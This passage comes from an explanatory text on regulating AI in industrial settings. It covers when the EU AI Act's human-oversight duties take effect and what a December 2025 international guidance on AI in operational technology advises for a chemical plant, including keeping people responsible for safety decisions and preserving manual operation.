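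These duties don't apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, education and the supply of gas, water and electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cars come under separate vehicle rules, so Article 14 wouldn't directly govern a system like FSD even after those dates. Being dangerous doesn't by itself put the chemical plant in a listed area, but its network might qualify as a safety component of regulated equipment, such as a pressure vessel.

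*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives more specific advice for the plant. US and Australian cybersecurity agencies published this non-binding guidance with partners from other countries in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance tells operators to consider first whether they need AI at all, to keep people responsible for safety decisions, and to make sure the equipment can return to a safe state if the AI fails. It warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run a plant manually, and that opaque models make faults harder to diagnose. It also says large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in such plants. Under this advice, the supplier's network could suggest valve settings or control the valves within fixed limits, but the plant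 would keep its independent relief valve and its staff would keep practising manual operation.
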